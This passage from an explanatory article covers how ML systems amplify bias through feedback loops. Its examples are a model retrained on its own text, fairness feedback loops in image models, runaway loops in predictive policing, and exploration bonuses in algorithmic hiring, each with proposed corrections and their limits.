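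The later rounds fit the claim less well. In the setting that ended at 19.38, MMLU had already dropped to 35.54 by the third round, when the gap was 15.90, almost the same as after the first. The largest jump in the gap came in round four, after most of the general decline. The paper also cites perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model had not deteriorated.

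The run on human text is better evidence that synthetic text caused the bias. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies damages general ability whoever wrote them, and MMLU scores fell by more than seven points in this run. But the gap widened only when the model trained on its own writing.

The return to 13.45 in one setting was hardly a recovery, since a gap can close when a model gets worse for everyone. By then, the model scored about as well on MMLU as it would by guessing among four answers, and its accuracy at choosing professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. Its accuracy was also 28.7 points lower for male nurses than for female nurses, compared with 8.8 points lower before it trained on its own text.

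The results have no error bars, and some of the movement is probably noise. In one setting, the gap for people who work as models went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 points in favour of men from one round to the next.

### Keeping human data in the loop

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found similar damage in images. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. Accuracy on datasets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. On one of these datasets, the gaps between groups in selection rates and error rates each grew by about 20 percentage points.

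The damage was worse when image generators were also trained on images made by earlier generators. In a dataset of celebrity faces with gender as the protected trait, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images. It was hard to predict which group or class would become dominant. In one chain of digit generators, the images drifted toward a shape like an 8, and the class that included the digit 8 grew as they did.

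Their remedy, STAR, rebalances each batch of training examples:

1. Collect more candidates than the batch needs, usually 25% more.
2. Use a model to label each candidate's group and outcome.
3. Try to fill an equal quota for every combination of group and outcome.
4. If a combination has too few candidates, fill the remaining places at random.

For chains of classifiers, STAR reduced the gaps on three of four datasets. It failed on the fourth, which covered seven racial groups, because the generator rarely produced recognisable faces from six of them, leaving too few to fill the quotas. Results were mixed when the generators also trained on their own output. Rebalancing the generators' data usually worked better than rebalancing the classifiers' data, but it could lower accuracy, and on one dataset it widened the gaps. Repeatedly selecting the same small group also exposes its members to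 more rounds of mislabelling.

Replacing half the synthetic data with real data slowed the decline considerably, which left less for STAR to improve. This agrees with the theorem, although real data may not stay representative. When Wyllie and colleagues also simulated people leaving a service that worked badly for them, the real half of the data became less balanced. For example, if a company's speech software misunderstands a regional accent, its new recordings may include fewer and fewer speakers with that accent.

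A team could miss all of this by testing each classifier against labels from the previous one. When Wyllie and colleagues did so in the same experiments, accuracy was close to 100% and the gaps almost vanished, because each model repeated its predecessor's mistakes. A builder therefore needs a test set with human labels that no version of the model has influenced. Some of the set has to be new each year, or it will stop resembling the people the system assesses.

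### When the system decides what anyone observes

A system can distort its data without labelling anything. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and those officers then produce more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls.

An urn holds red balls, which stand for recorded crimes in area A, and black balls, which stand for those in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The more often they patrol an area, the more crime they record there, and the more often they return.

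If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols does not reliably become even. It settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, almost all patrols eventually go to B, although B has only about 52% of the crime.

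Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from public health data. The busier area had 56.7% of the incidents but ended up with all the patrols. Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where police go. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's equation gives the busier area 59.9% of patrols. That is much closer to its share of incidents, but it assumes that residents report crime at the same rate in both areas.

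The correction is to discount crimes that police found because the system had sent them there. After finding a crime in A, the police keep the record only with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and vice versa. Suppose that over 1,000 days they spend 900 in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on 10% of days in each:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
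| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The remaining records correctly show equal crime. Another version keeps every record but weights each one in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, which discards less data. Residents' reports don't need this adjustment.

Because the correction only filters the input data, a police force could apply it to a vendor's software without seeing the code. In 300 simulated years with PredPol, a commercial system, the corrected predictions still varied noisily around the right split.

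The model has only two areas, and it assumes that officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate. If officers stop more people for the same behaviour in one area, that area's records will still be inflated after the correction. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that such relationships are often unknown and very hard to infer from the data. Ensign and colleagues also assume that an area with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the police, which is a policy choice.

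Pausing retraining would interrupt this loop, since the skewed records reach the model only when it updates. A pause wouldn't help where a decision changes the outcome itself, such as when a refused loan causes a business to fail. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that such effects are immediate.

### Selecting people the model is unsure of

Reweighting can't recover anything about an area that police never visit or applicants an employer never interviews. If a hiring model underrates a type of applicant and the firm rejects them all, the firm gets no evidence that the model was wrong. Exploration addresses this by deliberately selecting some people for whom the model's predictions are uncertain.

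The algorithm that Li and colleagues tested at the Fortune 500 firm ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chance of being hired. In simplified form:

score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

MIT Sloan calls the second term an "exploration bonus". Suppose a familiar type of applicant has an estimated chance of 30% and a bonus of 2 points, while a rarer type has an estimate of 27% and a bonus of 8. The firm interviews the rarer applicant, whose total is 35 rather than 32. As it interviews more applicants of that type, the uncertainty and the bonus shrink. If those applicants do well, the estimate for their type rises, and the firm keeps interviewing similar people without the bonus.

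Li and colleagues had records of 88,666 applications, and used those from 2018 and early 2019 to compare the algorithms with the firm's recruiters:

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

To make 27 hires, the firm would need about 84 interviews with the standard model, 100 with the exploring model and 270 with the recruiters. Exploration therefore takes up more of the time of highly paid staff than the standard model does, but much less than the recruiters' choices would. The comparison covers little more than a year, and the benefit of what the firm learns could last longer. In an extension in the working-paper version, exploring algorithms were better at learning about simulated changes in applicants' potential.

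The hiring rates are estimates, because the firm never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' results from similar people who did get interviews. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something that wasn't in the data, but recruiters saw largely the same résumé information and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the people strict screeners chose did no better than the people lenient screeners chose. This suggests that the screeners weren't using helpful information that the data lacked.

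A more serious limit is that "hired" means the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted. If interviewers underrate Black applicants, the algorithm will select more of them for interviews but record too many failures, and its estimates of their quality will become more certain while remaining too low. Exploration can correct for missing evidence, but it needs an outcome measure that is reasonably free of bias.

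The bonus also favors applicants from groups that are rare in the data, whether or not those groups are disadvantaged. At this firm, Black and Hispanic applicants were both rare and disadvantaged, making up only 13% of the pool. If women made up half of a firm's applicants and managers had consistently underrated them, the bonus would help them little, because the model would have plenty of data on them and its estimates would be wrong but have little uncertainty.

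Exploration doesn't require using protected traits. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Hiding these traits mainly led it to choose more Asian applicants and fewer white ones. The exploring algorithm also selected better candidates than a standard model with a quota for each group, and quotas are harder to defend legally.

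Some applicants miss out on interviews, like the familiar candidate in the example above, who had the better estimate. That seems defensible when the estimates are close and the uncertain candidate has a real chance. But the employer should limit how far an interviewee's estimate can fall below the best available one, because interviewing people with almost no prospects wastes their time to improve the firm's data.

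Exploration is much harder to justify when selection is a burden, as with Amsterdam's welfare investigations. A lender that explores may leave a borrower with a debt they can't repay. And if a model is least certain about a small minority, an uncertainty bonus would direct extra investigations at that minority. A small random sample spreads the burden more evenly. It also gives everyone a known chance of selection, which the reweighting described above requires. A rule that always picks the highest score doesn't provide this.
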